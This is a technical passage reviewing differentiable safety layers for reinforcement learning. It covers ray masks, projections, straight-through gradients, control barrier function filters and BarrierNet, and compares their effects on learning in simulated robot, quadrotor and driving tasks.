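At step $i$ the policy proposes $a_i$, the layer executes $\tilde a_i = g(s_i, a_i)$, and the simulator computes the next state, $s_{i+1} = f(s_i, \tilde a_i)$. Let $R_i$ be the sum of the rewards from step $i$ onward. Then

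$$\frac{dR_i}{da_i} = \left(\frac{\partial r_i}{\partial \tilde a_i} + \frac{dR_{i+1}}{ds_{i+1}}\,\frac{\partial s_{i+1}}{\partial \tilde a_i}\right)\frac{\partial \tilde a_i}{\partial a_i}.$$

The layer's Jacobian multiplies the whole bracket, which contains everything the executed action influences, now or later. If the Jacobian is zero, no later reward contributes to the gradient with respect to the action proposed at this step.

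The bracket contains further Jacobians, because a change in one state affects the next in several ways:

$$\frac{ds_{i+2}}{ds_{i+1}} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial s} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial \tilde a}\left(\frac{\partial g}{\partial s} + \frac{\partial g}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial \pi_\theta}{\partial s}\right).$$

The term $\partial f/\partial s$ describes the physics. A robot that is further along the aisle now will be further along a moment later. The term $\partial g/\partial s$ appears because the safe limit changes with the state. The last product describes the policy's reaction to the new state, which has to pass through the layer. If the layer halves every proposal, a signal that runs through a proposal and the policy's reactions at the next three steps is halved four times, to a sixteenth. If a projection corrects a one-dimensional action, the signal through the reaction is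 zero.

When a projection corrects every action of a one-dimensional policy throughout SHAC's window, the gradient is exactly zero and the policy does not change. PPO's objective is also flat there, but its noisy updates keep changing the policy until some proposed actions fall back into the safe set.

### Five requirements

Walter and colleagues list what a safety layer needs in this setting. The first two items are mandatory and the others desirable.

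1. It turns every action into a safe one.
2. It has a usable derivative everywhere, which rules out jumps. At a kink, any value between the slopes on the two sides will do.
3. It has no kinks, and its Jacobian has full rank, so that no direction of the gradient disappears.
4. It intervenes rarely.
5. It computes quickly.

Replacing an unsafe proposal with a fixed backup fails the second requirement. Projection meets the second requirement but fails the third. Walter and colleagues prove that with $d$ action dimensions, the projection's Jacobian at an unsafe proposal has rank at most $d-1$. Their proof covers zonotopes, which are convex, flat-sided, point-symmetric shapes that make safety calculations fast.

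No layer can fully satisfy the third and fourth requirements together. Suppose a layer left every safe action unchanged and had no kinks. Just inside the edge of the safe set, the executed action would follow the proposal exactly. Without a kink, it would still do so just outside, so a proposal slightly past the edge would lead to an unsafe action. A smooth layer that prevents this must therefore change some actions that were already safe.

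### The ray mask

Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, introduced the ray mask, which accepts this price. It draws a line from the centre $c$ of the safe set through the proposal and moves the action along that line towards the centre. Let $\lambda_a$ be the distance from the centre to the proposal, $\lambda_s$ the distance to the edge of the safe set in the same direction, and $\lambda_A$ the distance to the edge of the whole action range. With $d$ as the unit vector along the line, the executed action is

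$$\tilde a = c + \omega\,\lambda_s\, d .$$

The factor $\omega$ grows from 0 at the centre to 1 at the edge of the action range. In the linear form it is

$$\omega_{\text{lin}} = \frac{\lambda_a}{\lambda_A},$$

which compresses the whole action range evenly. Walter and colleagues add a hyperbolic form that changes safe actions less:

$$\omega_{\tanh} = \frac{\tanh(\lambda_a/\lambda_s)}{\tanh(\lambda_A/\lambda_s)} .$$

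For the robot that may propose up to 2 metres per second and safely execute up to 1, the two forms give:

| Proposed | Executed, linear | Slope, linear | Executed, hyperbolic | Slope, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.19 |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.07 |

The hyperbolic form barely changes a proposal of 0.5, but its slope shrinks for unsafe proposals, much as a projection's slope drops to zero.

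The Jacobian has full rank because the mask never maps two proposals to the same executed action. Along a line from the centre, $\omega$ always increases, so a proposal farther from the centre gives an executed action farther from the centre. Proposals on different lines stay on different lines. A small change to the proposal in any direction therefore changes the executed action. The derivative does not exist at the corners of the sets.

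A full-rank derivative can still make the gradient very small. If the robot could propose up to 4 metres per second, the linear slope would be 0.25 everywhere and the hyperbolic slope would be only 0.001 at the far end. When the safe set and the action range are discs with the same centre, the linear mask multiplies the gradient by the same factor in every direction. Walter and colleagues write that the linear mask shrinks the gradient only along the ray. This is true if sideways movement is measured as an angle, but sideways distance shrinks too, because the same angle covers less distance closer to the centre.

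### Related one-to-one maps

*Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems* (2021) had earlier used a similar map, the gauge map, which turns a box of network outputs into the safe set. It is the same as the linear ray mask when both use the same centre. The gauge map's centre is the action of a linear controller already known to be safe, which avoids searching for the geometric centre in every state. *Safe and Efficient Model Predictive Control Using Neural Networks* (2022) states that the gauge map is one-to-one and has a usable derivative everywhere for safe sets with flat sides.

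PPO doesn't need the derivative of such a map. Stolz and colleagues prove this with the argument Gros and colleagues used for projection, but they need no approximation because the mask is already one-to-one. In their tests with ten random seeds, PPO with the ray mask achieved an average return of 1,942 on a simulated walking robot with a limit on motor power, compared with 235 for replacing disallowed actions with random allowed ones. The two methods performed about equally on two quadrotor tasks.

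The ray mask needs a bounded action range, since it divides by the distance to the edge. Schneider and Kuhn (2026), in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, remove this restriction. They first clip an unsafe output $u$ to the boundary along its ray, which gives $q(u)$, and then pull every output slightly inwards:

$$p(u) = u_0 + r\!\left(\lVert u-u_0\rVert^2\right)\left(q(u)-u_0\right).$$

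Here $u_0$ is a fixed point inside the safe set, and $r$ rises towards 1 without reaching it. Clipping alone would map every unsafe output on a ray to the same point, but the factor $r$ keeps them distinct.

The drawback is that the executed action can never lie exactly on the boundary, where the best safe action often is. Take the robot's safe range of −1 to 1 and $r(\rho) = 0.5 + 0.5\rho/(\rho+1)$, one of the families they suggest. Executing 0.95 requires an output of 3, where the slope is 0.03, and executing 0.99 requires an output of 7, where the slope is 0.003. So the gradient shrinks as the policy approaches an optimum on the boundary.

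Schneider and Kuhn also tested the map on decisions that need no simulated physics. In choosing a portfolio of 11 assets with at most a quarter of the money in each, the map reached a Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of 0.70, compared with 0.60 for plain radial clipping and 0.44 for projection. Radial clipping merges all proposals on a ray, but this did not hurt its performance when the task was to distribute ride-sharing cars. It served 84 per cent of demand, the same as the new map, while projection served 72 per cent.

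### Using a different derivative in the backward pass

The safety layer determines which action the robot executes, but the learning algorithm can use a substitute for the layer's derivative when it computes the update. This surrogate gradient preserves the safety guarantee because it does not affect the executed action. The simplest choice, passthrough, replaces the layer's Jacobian with the identity matrix, as if the layer had not changed the action.

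This takes one line of code. The program passes on $a + \text{stopgrad}(g(s,a) - a)$, where the software treats the quantity inside stopgrad as a constant when differentiating. The value is exactly $g(s,a)$, and its derivative with respect to $a$ is the identity. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses the same construction in a simulator of random discrete events, with a softened version of each random choice in the backward pass. Its simulations stay exact, and its gradients worked well in practice despite their bias.

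For the robot behind the linear mask, passthrough doubles the gradient without changing its direction. More generally, Walter and colleagues argue that passthrough keeps the right direction if the action with the highest reward is safe, but warn that training with it can settle in the wrong place if that action is unsafe.

A two-dimensional example shows the error. An action is safe if both its coordinates lie between −1 and 1, and the reward is minus the squared distance to (3, 2), which is unsafe. The best safe action is the corner (1, 1), with a reward of −5. The policy can propose any action, and the layer moves unsafe proposals straight toward the origin until they reach the boundary.

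Suppose the policy starts by proposing (0, 1), and the step size is 0.1. Passthrough adds 0.2 times the difference between (3, 2) and the executed action to the proposal:

| Update | Proposal | Executed action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.60, 1.20) | (0.50, 1) |
| 3 | (1.54, 1.60) | (0.96, 1) |
| 5 | (2.35, 2.02) | (1, 0.86) |
| 10 | (4.35, 3.22) | (1, 0.74) |

The executed action comes close to the best corner after three updates, then moves away and settles at (1, 0.67), with a reward of −5.78. The difference between the target and this action is (2, 1.33), which lies on the same ray as the proposal. Each further update therefore moves the proposal outwards along the ray, and the layer maps it back to the same boundary point.

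The true Jacobian of the radial clip avoids this mistake. It removes the outward part of the gradient and keeps the part that turns the ray, so the executed action reaches (1, 1). Passthrough behind a projection also reaches (1, 1), because a projection onto the box clips each coordinate separately, and the second coordinate keeps rising until it reaches 1. The error comes from combining passthrough with a radial map. Limiting each coordinate of the proposal to 4 would also lead to (1, 1), because the first coordinate would stop at 4 while the second caught up.

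*Backpropagation through Combinatorial Algorithms* (2022) found the same kind of wasted movement when it replaced the derivative of an optimisation solver with the identity. A large part of the update did not affect the solution. The paper added a projection to remove that part, which in the example would mean removing the component along the ray.

### What is known about the bias

The idea comes from neural networks whose units output only 0 or 1. The derivative of this step function is zero almost everywhere, so backpropagation passes no learning signal through it. In a 2012 lecture, Geoffrey Hinton suggested backpropagating as if the step function were the identity. Bengio, Léonard and Courville named this the straight-through estimator in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013). They called it clearly biased and noted that it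 has the right sign for a single layer of units, but not necessarily for several. A policy that acts over many time steps resembles a network with several layers, because the gradient passes through the safety layer repeatedly.

According to *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025), the bias is low if whatever follows the random choice is nearly linear, and can be large otherwise. *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026) explains that this is because the estimator gives, on average, the exact gradient of a first-order approximation. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) finds that the condition for zero bias cannot hold in networks with several layers.

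These results do not carry over directly to safety layers. A random choice that gives 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise has a mean of 0.7, so its errors average out. A safety layer's errors do not, because it moves every unsafe action in the same direction. If the reward in the two-dimensional case were the linear function $2\tilde a_1 + \tilde a_2$, passthrough would settle at (1, 0.5) with a reward of 2.5, although (1, 1) would give 3.

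Projection has a closer parallel. *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks* (2026) reviews earlier work on BinaryConnect, which trains networks with two-valued weights. BinaryConnect amounts to lazy projected gradient descent, which keeps the unprojected point and projects it only to evaluate the gradient. Passthrough with a projection layer does the same with actions. BinaryConnect can fail to converge even on a convex problem, but its projection jumps between separate values, whereas a convex safe set has no gaps. According to the same review, using the identity as the surrogate derivative can be unstable near some local minima, while a better-matched surrogate gives updates that correlate with the true gradient.

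*Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information* (2025) argues that a biased gradient estimate that has little noise and takes little compute can match an unbiased one if the two usually point in similar directions.

### Three simulated tasks

Walter and colleagues trained SHAC, SAC and PPO with ten random seeds each on pendulum, quadrotor and building-energy tasks like those of Markgraf and colleagues. They tuned the settings without a safety layer and kept them when they added one.

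The table gives average returns without a layer, with plain projection and with the linear ray mask.

| Task | Layer | SHAC | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | none | −8 | −14 | −596 |
| | projection | −8 | −1,083 | −10 |
| | ray mask | −8 | −424 | −12 |
| Quadrotor | none | −157 | −1,046 | −1,710 |
| | projection | −333 | −338 | −402 |
| | ray mask | −251 | −377 | −379 |
| Energy | none | −114,164 | −5,225 | −2,739 |
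| | projection | −89,167 | −150,179 | −2,293 |
| | ray mask | −8,793 | −1,843 | −339,006 |

The quadrotor results show the damage to the gradient most clearly. Both layers greatly improved SAC and PPO because they kept the quadrotor in the region where it earns reward, but SHAC got worse despite this benefit. SHAC also learned more slowly, needing about 46,000 steps with projection and 67,000 with the ray mask, against 20,000 without a layer. Its return was higher with the ray mask than with projection, which is consistent with the mask's full-rank Jacobian, but the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap (−394 to −265 for projection, −307 to −197 for the mask).

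The energy results are harder to explain. SHAC did badly without a safety layer, and Walter and colleagues attribute this to noise in the task. They suspect that the ray mask helped by shrinking unreliable gradients. They also blame the mask's shrinking effect for PPO's collapse to −339,006, yet SAC earned the best return on this task with the same mask.

Some runs stalled, meaning that they did not converge within the allowed number of steps. For SHAC, the numbers out of ten were:

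| Layer and variant | Pendulum | Quadrotor | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No layer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Projection | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Projection with distance term | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear ray mask | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear ray mask with distance term | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear ray mask with passthrough | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Hyperbolic ray mask | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic ray mask with distance term | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Walter and colleagues attribute the two pendulum runs that stalled with projection to the total loss of gradient in one dimension. This mechanism is real, but one run also stalled without any safety layer, so two stalls against one is weak evidence against projection. The evidence against passthrough is somewhat stronger. Across all three tasks, passthrough stalled in 5 of 30 runs, while the same mask with its true Jacobian never stalled. If both were equally reliable, a split this uneven would occur about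 once in 20 comparisons.

Passthrough nevertheless matched unprotected training on the quadrotor in the runs that converged. Its larger gradient acts like a higher learning rate, which may explain both the better returns and the stalled runs in the balancing tasks. In the energy task, some of the highest-reward actions are unsafe, so the gradient can also point in the wrong direction. The averages exclude stalled runs, which makes passthrough's results look better than they were.

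### What the distance term repaired

Regularisation here adds the distance term from actor-critic training to the policy's loss. With projection, it raised SHAC's performance on the quadrotor to that of unprotected training. This is the best evidence that the missing gradient caused the earlier drop in performance, because the term supplies a gradient in the direction where projection removes it.

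The term helped less with the linear ray mask. It sped up learning on the quadrotor, but not to the level of unprotected training. The mask changes even safe actions, so the distance is above zero almost everywhere. For the robot in its aisle, the distance between $a$ and $a/2$ shrinks only as $a$ approaches 0, so the term keeps slowing the robot even when the proposed action is safe. With projection, the term becomes zero once the proposed action is safe.

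Used alone, the hyperbolic mask performed worse than projection on the balancing tasks, probably because its slope is so small for unsafe proposals. With the distance term added, it performed best of all variants on the quadrotor task, and all its runs converged on every task.

### Computing time

On the pendulum, SHAC training took 5.1 times as long with projection as without a safety layer, and 9.9 times as long with the ray mask. The factors for PPO were 4.5 and 8.1, so most of the extra time goes to computing the safe action and the rest to differentiating through the layer.

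Moving an action along a ray takes little computation. The ray mask was slow because the safe set was defined indirectly by limits on the next state, and the software had to solve an extra optimisation problem to find the set's centre. When the set is given explicitly, moving along a ray can be faster than projection. In Schneider and Kuhn's portfolio task, their radial map took 0.76 milliseconds per evaluation and projection took 5.81.

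### Smoothness against rare intervention

Walter and colleagues conclude that a safety layer's smoothness seems to matter more for learning than how rarely it intervenes. They base this on a comparison of two ways to find the centre for the ray mask. The zonotopic method fits a zonotope inside the safe set and uses its centre, which makes the mask change both safe and unsafe actions. The orthogonal method starts from the nearest safe action, continues straight through the safe set to the far side and takes the midpoint. With this method, the mask leaves safe actions unchanged.

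| Task | Zonotopic centre | Orthogonal centre |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −8 | −8 |
| Quadrotor | −251 | −432 |
| Energy | −8,793 | −79,594 |

The orthogonal variant intervenes less and did worse on two tasks, but it is also discontinuous. With the linear mask, the robot would execute a proposal of 1.00 unchanged but turn a proposal of 1.01 into 0.505. This breaks the mandatory second requirement and biases the pathwise gradient, as replacement does. The experiment therefore compares a continuous layer with a discontinuous one and does not isolate the effect of rare intervention.

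The two methods also find different centres when the action has more than one dimension. The pendulum gives the cleanest comparison because it is the only task in which both centres are exact. There the methods reach equal returns and converge after about 27,000 and 30,000 steps, with overlapping confidence intervals for the step counts.

The experiments also cover only three tasks, which is too few to establish a general ranking of the layers, although ten seeds are enough to show large differences within a task. None of the tasks has more than two action dimensions. In the pendulum and quadrotor tasks, the best action is usually safe, which favours both passthrough and the distance term. Only the energy task often rewards unsafe actions, and SHAC struggled there even without a safety layer.

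Projection with the distance term is a better test of rare intervention because it is continuous and does not change safe actions. On the quadrotor, it matched unprotected training, but the linear ray mask with the same term did not. On the energy task, every version of the ray mask did better than projection.

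## Barrier-function filters near obstacles, where some jumps cannot be removed

A projection onto a convex safe set never jumps. An obstacle can make the safe set non-convex, because a robot may be able to pass on the left or right but not go straight ahead. Engineers often handle obstacles with control barrier functions, which replace the exact safe set with simpler limits on the action.

### A speed limit that depends on distance

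A control barrier function $h(s)$ is positive inside the safe region, zero on its edge and negative outside. Suppose the state changes at the rate $\dot s = f(s) + B(s)\,\tilde a$, where $f$ describes what the system does on its own and $B$ how the executed action affects it. The filter permits an action only if

$$\nabla h(s)^\top\big(f(s) + B(s)\,\tilde a\big) + \alpha\, h(s) \ge 0 .$$

The first term is the rate at which $h$ changes. The system may approach the edge, but $h$ may fall no faster than α times its current value, so in continuous time $h$ never drops below zero.

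At each step the filter looks for the permitted action closest to the proposal $a$. This is a quadratic program, meaning that it minimises a squared distance subject to limits that are linear in the action. For a single obstacle, *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* gives the solution as a formula. Let η be the left-hand side of the condition for the proposed action. If η is at least 0, the proposal passes. Otherwise the filter executes

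$$\tilde a = a - \frac{\eta}{\lVert B^\top \nabla h\rVert^2}\, B^\top \nabla h .$$

Suppose a robot can move in any direction across a floor, its action is its velocity, and there is a round pillar ahead. If $h$ is the robot's distance from the pillar's surface and α is 1 per second, the condition limits its speed towards the pillar, in metres per second, to its distance in metres. At 0.5 metres, the filter changes a proposed velocity of 1 metre per second forward and 0.2 sideways to 0.5 forward and 0.2 sideways. This is a projection onto a half-plane, with the usual loss of gradient in the corrected direction.

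This filter's output does not jump when the proposed action changes or the robot moves. But if the proposed action is always to drive straight at the pillar's centre, the robot approaches the pillar ever more slowly and never gets round it.

### How the output can jump

Barrier conditions are linear in the action, so in any one state the set of permitted actions is convex, and the executed action changes continuously with the proposed action. The jumps occur when the state changes. They matter most for policies trained through a differentiable simulator, because jumps bias the gradient, which includes the effect of the state on the filter.

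Jumps can occur when a filter considers only the nearest obstacle. Suppose two pillars of radius 1 metre stand 1.2 metres apart, and a robot facing the gap, 1 metre from each pillar, proposes to drive through at 3 metres per second. Just left of the midline, the left pillar is nearest, and the filter changes the velocity to 2.52 metres per second forward and 0.64 to the right. Just right of the midline, the forward speed is the same, but the robot moves left at 0.64 metres per second. *Safety-Critical Control of Discontinuous Systems with Nonsmooth Safe Sets* (2024) notes that such abrupt changes in the constraints generally make the controller discontinuous.

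Enforcing both limits at once removes this jump. The robot now drives straight ahead at 1.67 metres per second, and the command changes gradually if the robot drifts to one side. A kink remains where the proposed forward speed rises past 1.67, because both limits start to bind and the executed speed stops rising. The policy then gets no gradient, as at any corner of a safe set. At a proposed forward speed of 3 metres per second, any proposed sideways speed up to 1.78 metres per second leaves the executed action unchanged.

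A program with several limits can also have no solution. The robot between the pillars can always stand still, but a car with momentum and limited brakes cannot always stop in time. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiable Control Barrier Functions for Vision-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, report that their programs easily became infeasible during training because the barrier conditions conflicted with the limits on the controls. They removed the control limits for training and restored them afterwards. Switching to a backup whenever the program has no solution would instead bring back the jump of a replacement layer.

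Even when a program always has a solution, the action it returns can jump or grow without bound as the state changes. *Regularity Properties of Optimization-Based Controllers* (Mestres, Allibhoy and Cortés, 2023) gives an example of a jump with one state variable $x$ and one action. The preferred action is 2, and the returned action $\tilde a$ must satisfy $x\tilde a \le 0$. The program returns 2 when $x$ is zero or negative and 0 when $x$ is positive. In another of the paper's examples, the action grows without bound as the state approaches a certain point. The program returns about −100 at a distance of 0.1 from that point and about −10,000 at 0.01.

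A similar jump can occur when two limits come to point in exactly opposite directions. In *Reformulations of Quadratic Programs for Lipschitz Continuity*, Agrawal, Lee and Panagou (2025) construct a two-dimensional example in which the permitted set shrinks to a line at $x = 0$. As $x$ passes zero, the second component of the action jumps from 0 to 1, although every coefficient in the quadratic program changes smoothly.

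### Conditions for continuity

Mestres and colleagues collect the known conditions. The table gives the main ones for programs with a strictly convex objective, convex constraints and smooth coefficients.

| Condition | Executed action as the state changes |
|---|---|
| Some action satisfies every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition) | continuous, but the rate of change can be unbounded |
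| Slater's condition, linear limits and a one-dimensional action | locally Lipschitz, so the rate of change stays bounded |
| The gradients of the binding limits are linearly independent | locally Lipschitz |
| Independent gradients, and no limit is merely touched without pushing on the action | differentiable |
| A solution exists, but none of the above holds | may jump or grow without bound |

A two-dimensional example from Agrawal and colleagues illustrates the first row. The filter returns the smallest action with $\tilde a_1 \ge 1$ and $\tilde a_1 + x_1 \tilde a_2 \ge 1 + x_2$. At $x_1 = 0.1$, raising $x_2$ from 0 to 0.005 raises $\tilde a_2$ from 0 to 0.05, ten times the change in the state. At $x_1 = 0.01$, this factor can reach 100. The two constraint boundaries become parallel as $x_1$ approaches 0, so a small shift in either moves their intersection a long way. The filter's output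 is continuous, but the gradient through it can be arbitrarily large.

The usual proof that the system stays in the safe region assumes that each starting state leads to only one trajectory, and a locally Lipschitz controller ensures this. Mestres and colleagues construct a system in which the optimization program meets Slater's condition, yet two different trajectories can start from the same state.

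For a single obstacle, *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) proves that the filter is locally Lipschitz if $B^\top \nabla h$ never vanishes, meaning that the action always affects the barrier. For the robot and its pillar, this vector has length 1 everywhere on the open floor. Where this vector vanishes, the controller is in general not locally Lipschitz, according to *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021).

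Lipschitz continuity is harder to guarantee with additional limits. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) could not guarantee it after adding bounds on the input. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) proves Lipschitz continuity for a class of systems whose limits are always compatible. The proof also shows that the number of limits binding at once cannot exceed the number of dimensions in the action.

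Agrawal and colleagues change the program instead of checking its properties. Their method needs one action that is known to satisfy every limit and that varies in a Lipschitz way with the state. It permits only actions within a ball centred on this action, whose radius is the distance to the closest limit. The filter pulls any proposal outside the ball straight back towards the centre. They prove that the resulting filter is Lipschitz even where the original limits become parallel.

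This method permits a smaller set of actions. For the robot between the pillars, standing still is an obvious choice of known safe action, and the closest limit is 1 metre per second away from it. The robot can therefore drive forward at up to only 1 metre per second instead of 1.67, and it cannot retreat faster than 1, although retreating is safe. Agrawal and colleagues also propose a larger set made of overlapping balls, but they have not proved that it gives a Lipschitz filter.

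### A gap that no continuous layer can bridge

Better programs cannot remove every jump. Suppose a robot drives forward at a fixed speed and will reach a pillar 1 metre wide in half a second. It chooses one sideways speed between −2 and 2 metres per second and keeps it until it has passed the pillar. It must move at least 0.5 metres sideways to clear the pillar, so the safe actions are sideways speeds of at most −1 or at least 1 metre per second.

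A layer that leaves every safe action unchanged executes −1 when the policy proposes −1, and 1 when the policy proposes 1. If the layer is also continuous, then by the intermediate value theorem some proposal in between makes the executed speed 0, and the robot hits the pillar. So no layer can be continuous, leave all safe actions unchanged and always return a safe action. Projection is discontinuous here, since its output jumps from −1 to 1 as the proposal passes 0.

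A continuous layer maps the interval of proposals to an interval of executed speeds. If all of these speeds are safe, they must lie on the same side of the pillar, so the layer has to change every safe proposal that would pass on the other side, not just a few. For example, the layer $\tilde a = \max(a, 1)$ sends every left-going proposal to the right.

The argument depends on the fixed forward speed. If the robot can also slow down freely, a continuous layer exists. With the pillar $d$ metres ahead, the robot clears it if its forward speed is at most $2d$ times its sideways speed. The layer can reduce any higher forward speed to that limit without changing the steering, so a robot steering straight ahead stops and safe actions stay the same. The impossibility therefore applies when it is too late to brake or when the system cannot stop, as with a fixed-wing aircraft.

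The barrier filter for a single pillar also avoids the gap by slowing the robot down, but it alters some safe actions. For example, it slows a robot that is heading diagonally past the pillar and would have missed it. A continuous filter also cannot free the robot from every dead end. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* cites a related result about states instead of actions. When the safe region surrounds an obstacle, there is at best a single unwanted resting point, which is unstable, so the slightest push frees the robot.

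### Choosing a side

If the robot cannot stop, the layer can choose a side early, while both are still easy to reach. Always passing on the right avoids a jump but sometimes takes the longer way. If the side instead depends on the robot's position, there is a jump where the choice changes. Choosing early still reduces the bias in the pathwise gradient, because that bias is proportional to the drop in return at the jump. Far from the pillar, passing on either side earns nearly the same return, while just in front of it the wrong choice may require a violent swerve.

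The layer can also choose the side at random. For a proposal $a$ between −1 and 1, it executes 1 with probability $(1+a)/2$ and −1 otherwise. Every executed action is safe, safe proposals stay unchanged, and the average executed speed equals the proposal. Only the probability changes, continuously, with the proposal.

Suppose the reward is $-(\tilde a - 0.4)^2$. Passing at 1 earns −0.36 and passing at −1 earns −1.96, so the expected reward rises by 0.8 for each unit increase in the proposal. A score-function method can learn from this slope, but differentiating each sampled outcome gives zero, because the executed speed is constant once the layer has drawn a side. A critic that estimates the value of both outcomes can also supply the slope, as half the difference between them. However, a policy that proposes a speed midway between −1 and 1 takes the worse side half the time. The robot would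 also waver in front of the pillar if the layer drew a new side at every control step, so the layer must keep the side it has drawn.

### The margin that a soft minimum costs

Where the jump comes only from switching between obstacles, smoothing can remove it. With $n$ barrier functions, the safe region is where the smallest of them is at least zero. The minimum has a kink wherever two barriers are equal, and this is why the nearest-pillar filter jumped. A soft minimum replaces it with

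$$\tilde h = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln \sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-\kappa h_j} .$$

The soft minimum $\tilde h$ never exceeds the true minimum and lies below it by at most $\ln(n)/\kappa$. A filter that keeps $\tilde h$ positive therefore keeps every $h_j$ positive, but it also rules out some safe states. For two barriers at κ = 10, the difference is at most 0.07, or 7 centimetres if the barriers are distances in metres. The filter would then block any gap narrower than 14 centimetres between two pillars.

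The gradient of the soft minimum is a weighted average of the gradients of the individual barriers, with most of the weight on the barrier with the smallest value. The table shows how quickly the weight moves from one pillar's barrier to the other's as the robot crosses the midline between the two pillars.

| κ | Largest loss of margin | Distance over which a pillar's weight rises from 10 to 90 per cent |
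|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 cm | 55 cm |
| 10 | 7 cm | 27 cm |
| 100 | 0.7 cm | 2.7 cm |

At κ = 100, a robot drifting sideways at 1 metre per second crosses the transition in about 0.03 seconds. If it updates its command every 0.1 seconds, it will usually cross the whole transition between updates, and the smooth filter will behave like a switch again. A gradient estimated from a few samples is then unreliable, as it is on a steep ramp.

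The table compares all four filters for the robot on the midline, with a proposed velocity of 3 metres per second straight ahead and κ = 10. The last column shows how much the executed sideways speed changes when the proposed sideways speed changes by 1.

| Filter | Forward speed | Sideways speed | Response to a sideways proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest pillar only | 2.52 | 0.64, with a jump in direction | 0.36 |
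| Both limits | 1.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft minimum | 1.55 | 0 | 1 |
| Ball around standing still | 1.00 | 0 | 0.33 |

The soft minimum is slightly slower than the program with both limits, but it has only one limit, so it preserves the policy's whole sideways gradient. However, Agrawal and colleagues point out that a combined limit may have no solution in states where the separate limits do.

### BarrierNet

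Xiao, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *BarrierNet*, trained neural networks through a barrier filter and let the networks adjust the filter too. One of their tasks uses a wheeled robot that controls its turning and acceleration and has to avoid a round obstacle. The first derivative of the barrier function does not contain these controls, so they differentiate it twice and require

$$\ddot h + (p_1 + p_2)\,\dot h + p_1 p_2\, h \ge 0 .$$

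The numbers $p_1$ and $p_2$ replace α. In an ordinary filter, an engineer sets them, often so cautiously that the robot stays further from obstacles than necessary. In BarrierNet, a neural network outputs them along with the proposed action. The safety guarantee holds in continuous time as long as $p_1$ and $p_2$ are positive and Lipschitz continuous.

Adjustable limits also give the network a gradient when the projection removes the one through its proposed action. In the simpler example with one number $p$ in place of α, when the robot is 0.5 metres from the pillar and the limit binds, it drives forward at $0.5p$. Changing the proposed forward speed then has no effect, but raising $p$ by 0.1 raises the executed speed by 0.05. This gradient falls to zero as the robot reaches the pillar.

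BarrierNet computes its backward pass the same way as other differentiable projections, so it also has no unique derivative at a kink. Mestres and colleagues show that under Slater's condition the solution still has a directional derivative in every direction as the state or another parameter of the program changes. The software has to use one of them.

The network learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, copying an existing controller's actions from 100 example trajectories in the task with the round obstacle. An ordinary network hit the obstacle, and a network with a fixed barrier filter avoided it by a wide margin. BarrierNet avoided it while staying close to the example path. Both filtered networks also stayed safe when the obstacle was larger than in training. In a traffic-merging task, BarrierNet let the gap between vehicles fall slightly below the required minimum when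 its training examples lay right on the limit, because the filter checks the condition only at discrete times.

The 2022 driving study applied BarrierNet to a network that steers from camera images. The network learned to imitate a planner that had access to the true positions, using about 400,000 training images, many from a simulator built on real driving footage. The table gives the results for avoiding another car in the simulator.

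| Version | Crash rate | Smallest clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Without barrier functions | 53% | 0.43 m |
| With barrier functions | 28% | 0.55 m |
| With barrier functions and true obstacle positions | 3% | 0.61 m |

The guarantee depends on how accurately the network estimates where things are. Errors in the obstacle's estimated sideways position were the most harmful, and Xiao and colleagues explain that this estimate roughly determines whether the obstacle is judged to be on the left or the right. They suggest covering each obstacle with a large off-centre disc, which blocks one side and keeps the car from getting stuck. This commits the car to a side beforehand, so a small error in the estimated position of an obstacle near the middle of the lane could put the disc on the wrong side.

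Another jump could occur with several obstacles, because the method assigns them to the filter's slots in order of distance. When two obstacles swap places in this order, each may suddenly get the other's learned parameters. The experiments had only one obstacle at a time, so this jump could not have occurred in them.

Xiao and colleagues also ran the system on a full-size car on a snowy test track, mostly with virtual obstacles. The car kept more clearance with the filter, and in one example the filter corrected a command that would not have avoided the car in front. These comparisons were qualitative. The study did not test a filter added after training, so neither the track results nor the simulator results separate the benefit of training through the filter from the benefit of having one.

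### Optimising the controller and the filter together

*Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) addresses the problem of robots getting stuck against obstacles. A linear controller would bring the system to a target if there were no obstacles. The filter keeps the system safe but can create new resting points at the obstacles' edges. The method adjusts the controller's gains, the filter's α and a weighting that sets how heavily the filter penalizes corrections to the action in each direction.

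The cost $L(\theta)$ measures how far the system is from the target during and at the end of a simulated run, averaged over random starting points. With the gradient of this cost, the method finds the new parameters by solving

$$\min_{y}\; \nabla L^\top (y-\theta) + \frac{\lVert y-\theta\rVert^2}{2\delta} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \gamma\delta\, C_i + \nabla C_i^\top (y-\theta) + \frac{\lVert y-\theta\rVert^2}{2\delta} \le 0 .$$

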